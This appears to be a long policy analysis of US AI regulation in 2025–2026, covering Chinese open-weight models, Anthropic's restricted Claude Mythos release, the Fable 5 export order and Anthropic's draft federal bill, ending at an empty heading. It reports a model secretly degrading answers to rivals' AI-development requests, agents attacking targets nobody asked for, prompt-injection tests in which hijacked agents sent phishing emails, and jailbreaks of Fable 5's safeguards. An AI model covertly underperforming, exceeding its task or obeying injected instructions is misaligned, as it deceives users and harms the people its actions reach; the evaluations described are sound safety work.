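The accusation that closed-model companies wanted a ban fits OpenAI's documents better than Anthropic's. In March 2025 OpenAI asked for a ban that could have covered Chinese open-weight models. Sixteen months later it signed a letter against premature restrictions on open models. The two positions are compatible if OpenAI wanted to ban only DeepSeek's online service, or only Chinese models that failed a security test, but its submission did not make this clear. OpenAI also kept warning about open models after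 signing. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised concerns in August about open-weight models with hacking skills close to those of the leading models.

### What independent tests show

Supporters of restrictions often combine four claims: that Chinese developers copy American models, that the Chinese models contain hidden vulnerabilities, that criminals can misuse them, and that their success gives China a national advantage. Each claim needs its own evidence and remedy.

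Most of the public American evidence comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. CAISI works for a government that wants American companies to win. When it published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates". In 2025 CAISI found that an American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance, but in May 2026 it reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI's willingness to publish a result that favours a Chinese company makes its other findings more credible.

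#### Copying

None of these evaluations measures how much of a Chinese model's ability came from distillation. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that the security company Graphistry suspected GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Z.ai did not comment. Distillation is not in itself illegal.

CAISI's test results are consistent with copying. V4 Pro performed about as well as American models released two months earlier on tests that DeepSeek chose, but on CAISI's own set, which included private tests, it matched a model released eight months earlier. A distilled model might do better on familiar problems than on new ones, but so might a model trained with the public tests in mind. The reports of delays at Z.ai are therefore stronger evidence of copying than the test scores.

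#### Hidden vulnerabilities

OpenAI had warned that China could make DeepSeek manipulate its models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* found serious weaknesses but did not report deliberate sabotage. Testers hid malicious instructions in material that AI agents had to read. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents built on leading American models. In a simulation, some hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

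Not all Chinese models share this security weakness. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), none of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2. It also resisted new, automatically generated attacks better than the other open models tested, though not as well as closed American ones. Requiring every model to pass a hijacking test would address this danger more precisely than a ban based on nationality. However, such tests could miss a deliberate flaw that only a secret phrase activates, so they cannot completely rule out the danger OpenAI fears.

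#### Misuse

There is good evidence that criminals could misuse these models. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, but none of ten practical tasks that involved turning software flaws into attacks. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did. These results understate the danger, because CAISI tested the model with its safeguards in place and a user could remove them.

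Kimi K3 was more capable than GLM-5.2. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, a joint British and American report from July 2026, found that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the result shows a threat to small, poorly protected companies more than to banks. On a harder test involving 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so 20 times on average.

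UK AISI estimates that GLM-5.2's hacking abilities trailed those of leading closed models by four to seven months, while most open models it tested in 2025 had trailed by six to ten months. Defenders therefore have less time to repair their systems before similar abilities become available without safeguards. Z.ai responded to this danger in August by giving security partners two weeks to test GLM-5.3 before publishing the weights. The danger is the same whether an open model is Chinese or American, and banning American companies from using Chinese models would not stop criminals from downloading them.

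#### National advantage

CAISI's tests show China close behind the United States. In May 2026, CAISI put the usual gap at about eight months. It judged GLM-5.2, released in June, to be similar overall to an OpenAI model from the previous December. Chinese models were also spreading quickly. Downloads of DeepSeek's models rose nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025.

These tests do not measure military strength, and a model's popularity does not necessarily give its developer's government power over the users. Amodei's argument about national advantage depends on what China can build, while OpenAI's 2025 submission also warned about foreign use of Chinese models. Chip controls address Amodei's concern, but to reduce foreign use, a government would have to restrict it or help American companies offer models that are as cheap.

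### Policy by December 2026

According to Zhou, the United States had not banned Chinese open-weight models or put their developers on the Entity List by mid-October. It had come close to listing DeepSeek, but Collins (2026) reported in June, in *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence*, that the White House had held back to avoid raising tensions with China.

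Congress was considering narrower limits. A House bill introduced on 1 October would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software built on them. A section of the Senate's annual defence bill would bar the Defense Department from using models from ten named companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. It would also bar other developers' models if they were substantially derived from those companies' models, including by distillation. An American start-up that adapted a Chinese model could therefore lose government customers even if it had copied nothing unlawfully.

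Anthropic acted against distillation without waiting for a law. In October it said new technical defences had cut the amount of reasoning outsiders could extract from its models by 90% to 99%, Zhou reports. It had also banned tens of thousands of accounts. Sacks suggested that such defences could reduce the need for government intervention. Mandatory safety testing, Amodei's other request, had not become federal law, and the government still relied on voluntary reviews.

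The government did act on chips. On 19 November the Commerce Department closed a route by which Chinese companies had rented American chips in other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres need a licence to use advanced chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. Most buyers in five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, also need licences for such chips. Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) points out that export controls cannot recall published weights. They can still restrict what developers need to train the next model.

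The rule gave Anthropic much of what it had requested on chips and went against Nvidia's commercial interest, but this does not show that Anthropic's lobbying produced it. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule, said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written it. Anthropic had little influence with the administration, which had forced two of the company's models offline with an export-control order in June.

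The rule may benefit American developers because it raises their Chinese competitors' costs and could lower their own. The Business Times reported that Asian data centres were approaching American customers to replace Chinese demand. The hourly rent for one advanced Nvidia chip fell 7% between the end of October and 24 November, though a change over a few weeks may have other causes. Z.ai had hoped to release GLM-5.5 by the end of the year, but a person familiar with its plans said the rule could delay the model until 2027. Four days after the rule took effect, the company released the smaller GLM-5.4 and said a new design let the model match others about three to four times its size.

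## The restricted release of Claude Mythos, 2026

On 7 April 2026, less than four months before Amodei denied wanting a ban on open-weight models, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at breaking into software for general release. Harold Brown had electrocuted dogs to show that a competitor's current was deadly, whereas Anthropic was warning about its own product. In both cases the public had to rely on tests that few outsiders could repeat.

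OpenAI had also held back a model in February 2019, when Amodei and Clark both worked there. It announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several plausible paragraphs, but published only a small version because it feared people would use the full one for fake news, spam and impersonation. Some researchers accused the company of seeking publicity and of keeping academics from studying the model. OpenAI then released larger versions in stages. In August two graduate students at Brown University published their own replica of the full model, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI released the original in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This may have been because GPT-2 was never very dangerous, or because the people who might have misused it had not yet learned how.

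### Project Glasswing

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same level soon, and wanted defenders to repair important software before then.

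Outsiders could check a few of these claims immediately, because Anthropic published technical details of some flaws that had already been fixed. For many others it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. The hash doesn't reveal the document's contents, but it lets anyone confirm later that the document hasn't changed. Once a repair was ready, Anthropic could therefore prove that it had known about the flaw in April.

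Eleven outside organisations joined the project at its launch, including Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that maintain important software also got access. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations, many of them in the power, water and healthcare sectors, from more than 15 countries (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity.

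### What Anthropic stood to gain and lose

The restriction cost Anthropic money. For nine weeks it kept its best model off the general market while competitors went on selling theirs. It also committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the project and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. The credits probably cost it less than their face value, because customers normally pay more for usage than it costs to run the model. The restriction may also have reduced sales only modestly, since limited computing capacity might have constrained them anyway. When Anthropic released a model of this class to the public, it rationed subscribers' use because it was unsure it had enough capacity.

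The project also had commercial benefits. The partners included some of the world's largest technology companies, and once the credits ran out, they would pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Anthropic had also begun selling Claude Security, a service that scans customers' code for flaws. Sam Altman compared the company's approach to announcing that it had built a bomb and then offering to sell people a shelter for $100 million.

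Other sceptics objected to the secrecy. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Gary Marcus, who had testified beside Altman in 2023, quoted one who said the announcement "smells overhyped" because outsiders could not evaluate the model or see how much people had helped it. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host whom critics accused of spreading the alarm, put the chance that Anthropic had overstated the model's abilities at 50% in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*.

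### Attacking software and finding its flaws

The British government's AI Security Institute, which had no product to sell, tested the model. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, says the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises. No model could solve any of these before April 2025. The institute also ran a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

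The simulated network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, as in the later test of Kimi K3. The AI Security Institute therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended networks. In May the institute tested a newer version. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that this version finished the attack in six of ten attempts and also completed a second simulation, which no earlier model had done.

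Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined public results from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can exploit flaws, into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. These intervals overlap, and one of the four tests that contributed most to the Mythos lead was Anthropic's own. But together with the British results, the index supports Anthropic's claim of a leap in exploiting flaws.

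Some people had concluded that GPT-5.5 was just as good as Mythos Preview. Epoch AI traced this partly to tests of an early version of Mythos Preview, which was weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners. Several of the older benchmarks were also nearly saturated, and a benchmark cannot measure the gap between two models that both score close to the maximum.

Anthropic's claim about finding flaws is harder to judge. Across 21 large organisations, reports of serious vulnerabilities rose to 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But the partners had begun searching much harder, with up to $100 million in free usage. An older model might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. The start-up AISLE reported that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, although recognising a known flaw may be easier than finding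 it unprompted.

Two partners' experiences show how much the results depended on the software. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated the model on par with elite security researchers, though the model found no new kinds of flaw. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The curl project's leader saw no evidence that the model was better than earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear, and that the model's advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws mattered. Those improvements can still save security staff a great deal of work.

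### How soon competitors caught up

In June Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within six to 12 months. OpenAI was already close. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, the British institute had estimated in February that AI's hacking abilities were doubling every 4.7 months. Both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded that pace, so part of the jump came from progress across the industry.

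By December, OpenAI had probably passed Mythos Preview, the April model, which had scored 29.2% on CyScenarioBench, a test of complete attacks. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists scores of 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber and 76.3% for Anthropic's newest model. The comparison is rough because each company's models faced different tasks.

In late June, Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* reported two security evaluations in which Chinese systems had caught up with the best American models. But in July, the Chinese model Kimi K3 completed fewer steps of a simulated network attack than Mythos Preview had in April. Anthropic was right that its lead would be short, at least over OpenAI, but it is too early to say whether "many" companies will match Mythos Preview within a year.

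### Fable 5 and the limits on AI development

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Approved partners could use the same underlying model with fewer restrictions, under the name Claude Mythos 5. For everyone else, separate AI systems called classifiers checked requests and passed those about hacking, biology or chemistry to an older model, Opus 4.8. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 each cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview.

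On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built strong enough safeguards. A week later, it described its own safeguards as robust enough for general release. The company had been working on them for months, but it had also confidentially filed for a stock-market listing just over a week before the launch, according to Goldman (2026) in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*.

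Anthropic also limited the use of Fable 5 for building competing models, and at first it hid this from affected users. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, by the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert, preserves the original wording. If someone asked for help with work such as building the systems that train large models, Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would deliberately make the answer less useful through methods that included rewriting the request and adjusting the model's internal workings. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

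Anthropic's stated reason was safety. Its *System Card* (2026) says the company worried about speeding up AI development overall, and especially about helping other developers build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but the developers most willing to break those terms would ignore an unenforced ban.

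Critics saw the policy as an attempt to hold back competitors. Lambert called the hidden limits "market entrenchment tactics". Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, said that Anthropic still let itself use its best model for frontier research, so AI would keep advancing while the balance of power shifted towards Anthropic. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House, wrote that the policy greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety had been "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Goldman notes that the critics included safety experts who usually side with the company.

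Anthropic changed the policy within two days. It apologised and told Goldman that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". It kept the limit but stopped deceiving users about it. Anthropic would now visibly send requests about frontier development to an Opus model, as it did with hacking requests, and programmers who reached Fable 5 through their own software would get a refusal with a reason. The programmer Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop such refusals altogether.

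The details of the policy fit the critics' explanation better than Anthropic's. If Anthropic was worried about developers with poor safeguards, it could have offered full access to those with good ones. It offered vetted access for security work and biology but announced nothing similar for AI development. Its own system card also weakened the case for urgency. The card rated the model well below Anthropic's engineers in AI research and reported no sustained doubling in the company's rate of progress, though a smaller acceleration might still be worrying.

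The limit did Anthropic little harm and denied competitors a useful tool, which fits Salop and Scheffman's description of raising rivals' costs. Google and OpenAI had their own strong models, so the burden probably fell hardest on smaller developers and independent researchers. This does not rule out a sincere motive. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* lists three possible reasons for withholding the model: profit, national security, and a wish to build a lead large enough to make a later pause possible. Any of the three would lead to the same policy. The newsletter argued that who should be entitled to make this decision mattered more than why Anthropic had made it.

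### The order of 12 June

Three days after the launch, the US government took the decision away from Anthropic. Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials, who sent him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. According to Fortune (2026), Jassy also said he was concerned about the hacking abilities of every leading company's models. His warning is harder to dismiss as an attack on a competitor because Amazon had invested in Anthropic and sold access to its models, so it stood to lose if the government acted.

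At 5:21 on Friday afternoon, Anthropic received an export-control order that barred all foreign nationals, including its employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, wherever they were. To be sure of complying, the company shut off both models for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

The two sides disagree about what happened that day. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and had acted reluctantly after he refused. A summary by The AI Daily Brief describes three calls in which Amodei argued that the jailbreak was narrow and asked for more time and information, but would not commit to taking the model down. Anthropic says it got a 90-minute deadline with no details of the threat.

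They also disagree about the danger. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. According to the company, it had exposed a few minor, already known flaws that GPT-5.5 and other public models could also find. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios in *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the government's response was "way out of line" with the findings, because the researchers had asked the model only what ordinary defenders ask.

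Officials answered that the National Security Agency had reviewed Amazon's findings, but the public has not seen that review. Independent testing gave some support to the government's view that people could get past the safeguards. Anthropic said at the launch that outside testers had found no universal jailbreak, one that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of tasks, but that the British institute had made progress towards one. Transformer reported that the institute's researchers found their first jailbreak in only a few hours and came close to a universal one within days. These results do not show that Amazon's technique was dangerous or that Fable 5 was riskier than models still on sale.

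On 26 June the government let more than 100 American institutions use Mythos 5 again. Four days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the order, after Anthropic added protection against Amazon's technique. DW reports that the company also agreed to look for security risks and address them. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July (Bove, 2026), 19 days after the order.

### The split among Trump's allies

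Bessent, one of the first officials to warn about Mythos, backed strong action. He had also helped complete an executive order on cybersecurity, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Lutnick issued the June order and later negotiated its end.

Sacks defended the order in mid-June. By the end of the month, after the White House had also asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6, he was warning against restrictions on America's best models. He wrote that President Trump had said the way to win the AI race was to favour innovation, and that "we deviate from that strategy at our peril". His two positions are compatible if he saw the first order as an exception and the second request as the start of a policy. The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky told Axios that government-controlled delays were "hugely bearish" for AI companies because they could lower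 the companies' valuations.

Ball criticised the export controls but thought the security problems were real. *The Once And Future Fable #5*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, summarises Ball's argument that the White House had no plan largely because it and others had insisted that AI would never pose catastrophic risks. Ball also noted that CAISI, the government's testing centre, was under a stop-work order for most of the dispute. Officials therefore made their most drastic decision about an AI model without the staff employed to test such models.

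### Whether the warnings backfired

Many people blamed Anthropic for its own trouble, arguing that a company that calls its technology dangerous should expect officials to restrict it. Anthropic's warnings probably did contribute. Bessent was leading the government's response to Mythos because he feared for the financial system, so White House officials sent Jassy to him. Without the April announcement, a report of a jailbreak might have gone to a less senior official and caused less alarm.

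The order had other causes besides the warnings. Amazon's report prompted it, and Amodei declined to withdraw the model. Anthropic also had a poor relationship with the administration. AI Central's *Investor and Informant* recounts that Amodei had insisted on contract terms barring the use of Claude for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that the administration had then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The two sides had begun to reconcile by late April, so it is unclear how much the dispute mattered in June.

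OpenAI's experience suggests that silence would not have protected Anthropic for long. OpenAI had not withheld its best model from the public in April, yet within two weeks of the June order the government asked it to limit GPT-5.6. Anthropic received a legal order rather than a request, and the warnings or the quarrel may explain this harsher treatment. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond compared the administration to a promoter of X-ray glasses that notices they can see through its own walls. Mowshowitz added that some people now blamed the manufacturer for mentioning it.

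The order also fits poorly with the theory that Anthropic was using fear to control regulation. The regulatory adviser Eric Miller made that charge in July in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026). He argued that the safety tests and other rules Amodei wanted would entrench Anthropic, much as if brand-name drug makers had designed the approval process for generics. But Anthropic could not control the officials it had alarmed, and the first strong federal action to follow its warnings took only its own products off the market.

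Anthropic's losses don't by themselves show that its motives were unselfish, because a selfish plan can also fail. Only the losses it expected when it made its choices can show what it was willing to give up. It knew in April that withholding Mythos Preview would lose it sales, and in June that keeping customers' data for 30 days, to help detect attacks, would put some of them off. It had little reason to expect the export-control order. The losses it knowingly accepted are evidence that it believed in the danger, though it may have expected the publicity and new customers to make up for them.

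Anthropic's conduct afterwards is consistent with sincere concern. On the evening the order arrived, it repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models, provided that Congress set out a fair and transparent process. It has kept restricting its strongest models. In October it widened access for security professionals through three levels of vetting, and in December it was still selling Mythos 5.2 only to vetted organisations, at less than a third of Mythos Preview's price. By then, restricting access would have had little publicity value. The limits on AI development are harder to defend on the same grounds, because they burdened other developers and hardly affected Anthropic.

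## Anthropic's draft federal bill and the proposal to slow AI development together

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed the Advanced AI Framework, a plan for federal rules on powerful AI that included independent safety tests of the most capable models. President Trump was urging Congress to override state AI laws. American Bazaar (2026) reported that on 10 June, two days before the government's order against Fable 5, Anthropic asked Congress not to override them without passing a "rigorous" law on catastrophic risks. That autumn, some critics said Anthropic's proposal to slow AI development would hold back its rivals, while others said its draft bill was too weak to restrain Anthropic itself.

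### The pacing essay

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies had to slow down. He wrote that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and that this could outrun people's ability to control it. He was also alarmed by the OpenAI agents that had reached Hugging Face's systems, because they had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. They did little damage, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

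He did not propose to stop training models. His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier developer would give outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, the kind of continuing access that employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

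Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably. The blogger Trent wrote in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (2026) that slowing the frontier "functions like a moat". Karpf pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, had just had two profitable quarters and was about to sell shares to the public. He was willing to suppose that Amodei's concern was genuine, but added in his newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), that it was not enough to make Amodei delay the share sale.

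Whether a slowdown protects the leading company depends on its design. Suppose the leader's model scores 100 on some measure of ability and a rival's scores 80. If every company may improve by 10 points a year, the rival is still 20 points behind after two years. If instead no company may go above 110 during those two years, the rival has time to catch up. Amodei wrote of limiting the rate of progress, which is closer to the first design. He also wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He may have meant only that careful companies would not lose out to careless ones, but a company that is behind could reasonably read it as a promise that the leaders would stay ahead.

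### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Any company may delay its own products, but antitrust law treats an agreement among competitors to delay theirs much more harshly, because customers then cannot turn to another supplier. Amodei acknowledged that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

A hypothetical case shows why agreements to slow development are legally suspect. Two developers each spend $10 billion on a new model every six months, mainly to stop customers from leaving for the other. If they agree to release one model a year, each saves $10 billion a year and neither loses customers to the other, but their customers wait twice as long for improvements. The companies save the money whether or not they use the extra months to make their models safer. Yet a developer that wanted those months for safety work could not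 easily take them alone, because its customers would leave.

Good intentions are a poor defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, but the Court held that antitrust law does not let competitors decide that competition itself is harmful.

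Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed exempting AI companies' cooperation on safety from antitrust law. Gold (2026) reported in September that senators had tried to attach such an exemption to the annual defence bill (*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

Opponents say an exemption would license a cartel. It would remove the threat of triple damages for the companies that could profit most from restricting output, and might let them decide what counts as safety. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse" and propose another way to structure safety talks. A debate in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) raised the possibility that no exemption is necessary, because existing law can already distinguish genuine, narrow safety cooperation from collusion.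 That is plausible for sharing test methods or signs of an attack, but less reassuring for an agreement to release models more slowly, since restricting output is that agreement's whole purpose.

The cartel objection is much weaker if the companies do not control the terms. Congress could protect only limits that a public agency had approved for a fixed period, require evidence that developers were using the time for safety work, and keep any discussion of prices or customers illegal. Amodei's plan included part of this, because outside evaluators would confirm that companies had taken enough time to make their models safe. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Karpf replied that bank supervisors have influence because the government can impose serious penalties, which METR cannot do.

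Congress could also set a speed limit. The companies would then be obeying a law and wouldn't need an agreement with one another, and the Noerr-Pennington doctrine already lets them lobby for such a law together. Amodei moved towards this position on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposed federal legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and pacing of the frontier. By then Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators.

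### What the leaked draft contained

The draft bill Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices was much milder. *Politico* published the confidential draft on 16 October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the bill's conditions for blocking a model. The risk had to be foreseeable and imminent, and it had to involve either the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage. It also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, so a financial crash caused by AI trading programs would not have counted, however large.

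Imminence could be the hardest of these conditions to meet. The botnet that Amodei feared in September would have exceeded the $1 billion threshold many times over, but he thought it was six to 12 months away, so a judge might well decide that it was not imminent.

Critics compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, sponsored in July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the act's duties, which vary with the developer's size and include risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports. The act grew out of a longer discussion draft from June, which defined catastrophic risk using the same figures as Anthropic's, according to Your AI Reference (2026).

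| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm that counts as catastrophic | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Same figures in the June discussion draft | Same figures |
| Who can stop a model | A federal court, if the Commerce Department petitions it | The Commerce Department, by emergency order | Nobody, under this law |
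| Independent evaluators | Required, without licences or standards | Required, with licences and standards | Not required |
| State laws on catastrophic AI risk | Mostly overridden | Mostly overridden | Not applicable |

#### Blocking a model

Under Anthropic's draft bill, an evaluator who discovers that a model on public sale can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. To block the model, the department would then have to build its own case and take it to a federal court. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator. The judge would also have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected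 that the draft did not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model on sale.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend a model before a hearing. The developer could then request a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could later appeal to the federal courts in Washington, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). Violating the law's emergency provisions could cost a developer up to $10 million per violation per day. Both bills put the burden of proof on the government, but Anthropic's draft would keep the model on sale during a dispute unless the court acted quickly, while the FRONTIER Act would take it off sale.

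The bills are closer on protecting companies from improvised government orders. Anthropic's draft would bar other agencies and officials from suspending a model. The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk.

#### Choosing and paying the evaluators

Anthropic's draft would let a developer pay its evaluator as long as the fee did not depend on the result. The developer could not pay more for a favorable result, but the evaluator would still have a reason to please the developer if it wanted to be hired again. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, adds that the developer would choose the evaluator, who would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company.

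Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". SB 53 requires no independent evaluation, so even a lenient audit would be a new duty for companies in California. But a lenient audit could also lead officials and customers to trust a model more than they should.

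#### Overriding state laws

Anthropic's draft would have preempted, or overridden, state rules on public disclosure, independent evaluation and incident reporting, including the main provisions of SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a newer Illinois law, SB 315. It would not have affected state child-safety and civil-rights laws.

Hashim found the FRONTIER Act similar in most of this, with one important difference. Anthropic's draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. SB 53 doesn't give California that power, but another state might pass a stronger law, and a judge might issue an order under ordinary state law. Calvin therefore thought the draft would probably make it harder to get a court to restrict a frontier model than it is today.

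The draft also did not let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or define what makes a model safe, so only Congress could have tightened the rules. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, argued that a law overriding many state safety laws should at least create a federal system that can change over time.

Obernolte and Trahan had already proposed this trade in their June discussion draft, which included a three-year preemption clause, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called that draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged that its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good. Hashim also writes that Anthropic's draft improved on the FRONTIER Act, with good rules on protecting AI companies from security breaches and provisions on models that escape containment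 and AI that automates AI research.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, answered the critics in a statement that Mowshowitz reprints. He wrote that congressional offices had wanted to see the Framework written as a bill, and that the draft did not include everything Anthropic hoped to see in law. He said Amodei's pacing ideas were so new that the company was still working out whether it could turn them into legislation.

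Cimino said Anthropic had held since 2024 that only a very strong federal standard could justify overriding state safety laws. He compared the arrangement to federal law on nuclear safety. The draft preserved people's right to sue under states' common law, so a developer that caused a disaster could still owe damages. He added that some members of Congress would hesitate to pass any AI law that did not limit regulation somewhere. But he promised to revise the text to make clear that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model.

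He defended the court procedure as a guard against abuse of the substantial power to halt a model, and compared it to how courts handle urgent workplace dangers. He accepted that the bar must not be so high that the government never uses the power. He wrote that the thresholds came directly from California law, but that it was probably time to reconsider them.

Mowshowitz thought the workplace comparison failed because a dangerous factory can do only limited harm, whereas some mistakes with AI might be impossible to undo. He noted that even in workplace cases, a judge can order a temporary halt without first notifying the employer. He took the danger of government abuse seriously, but preferred a formal power to suspend a model at once, followed by a quick challenge in court. He thought officials already had this power in practice, as Fable 5 had shown, but used it without proper procedure.

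On 7 December Amodei went further than Cimino. He acknowledged mistakes, said his team had exceeded its intended task, and admitted that he had not read the text himself, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). The draft is therefore weaker evidence of what Amodei personally wanted, but it is still good evidence of what Anthropic asked for, because congressional offices received it as the company's proposal.

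### The November statement

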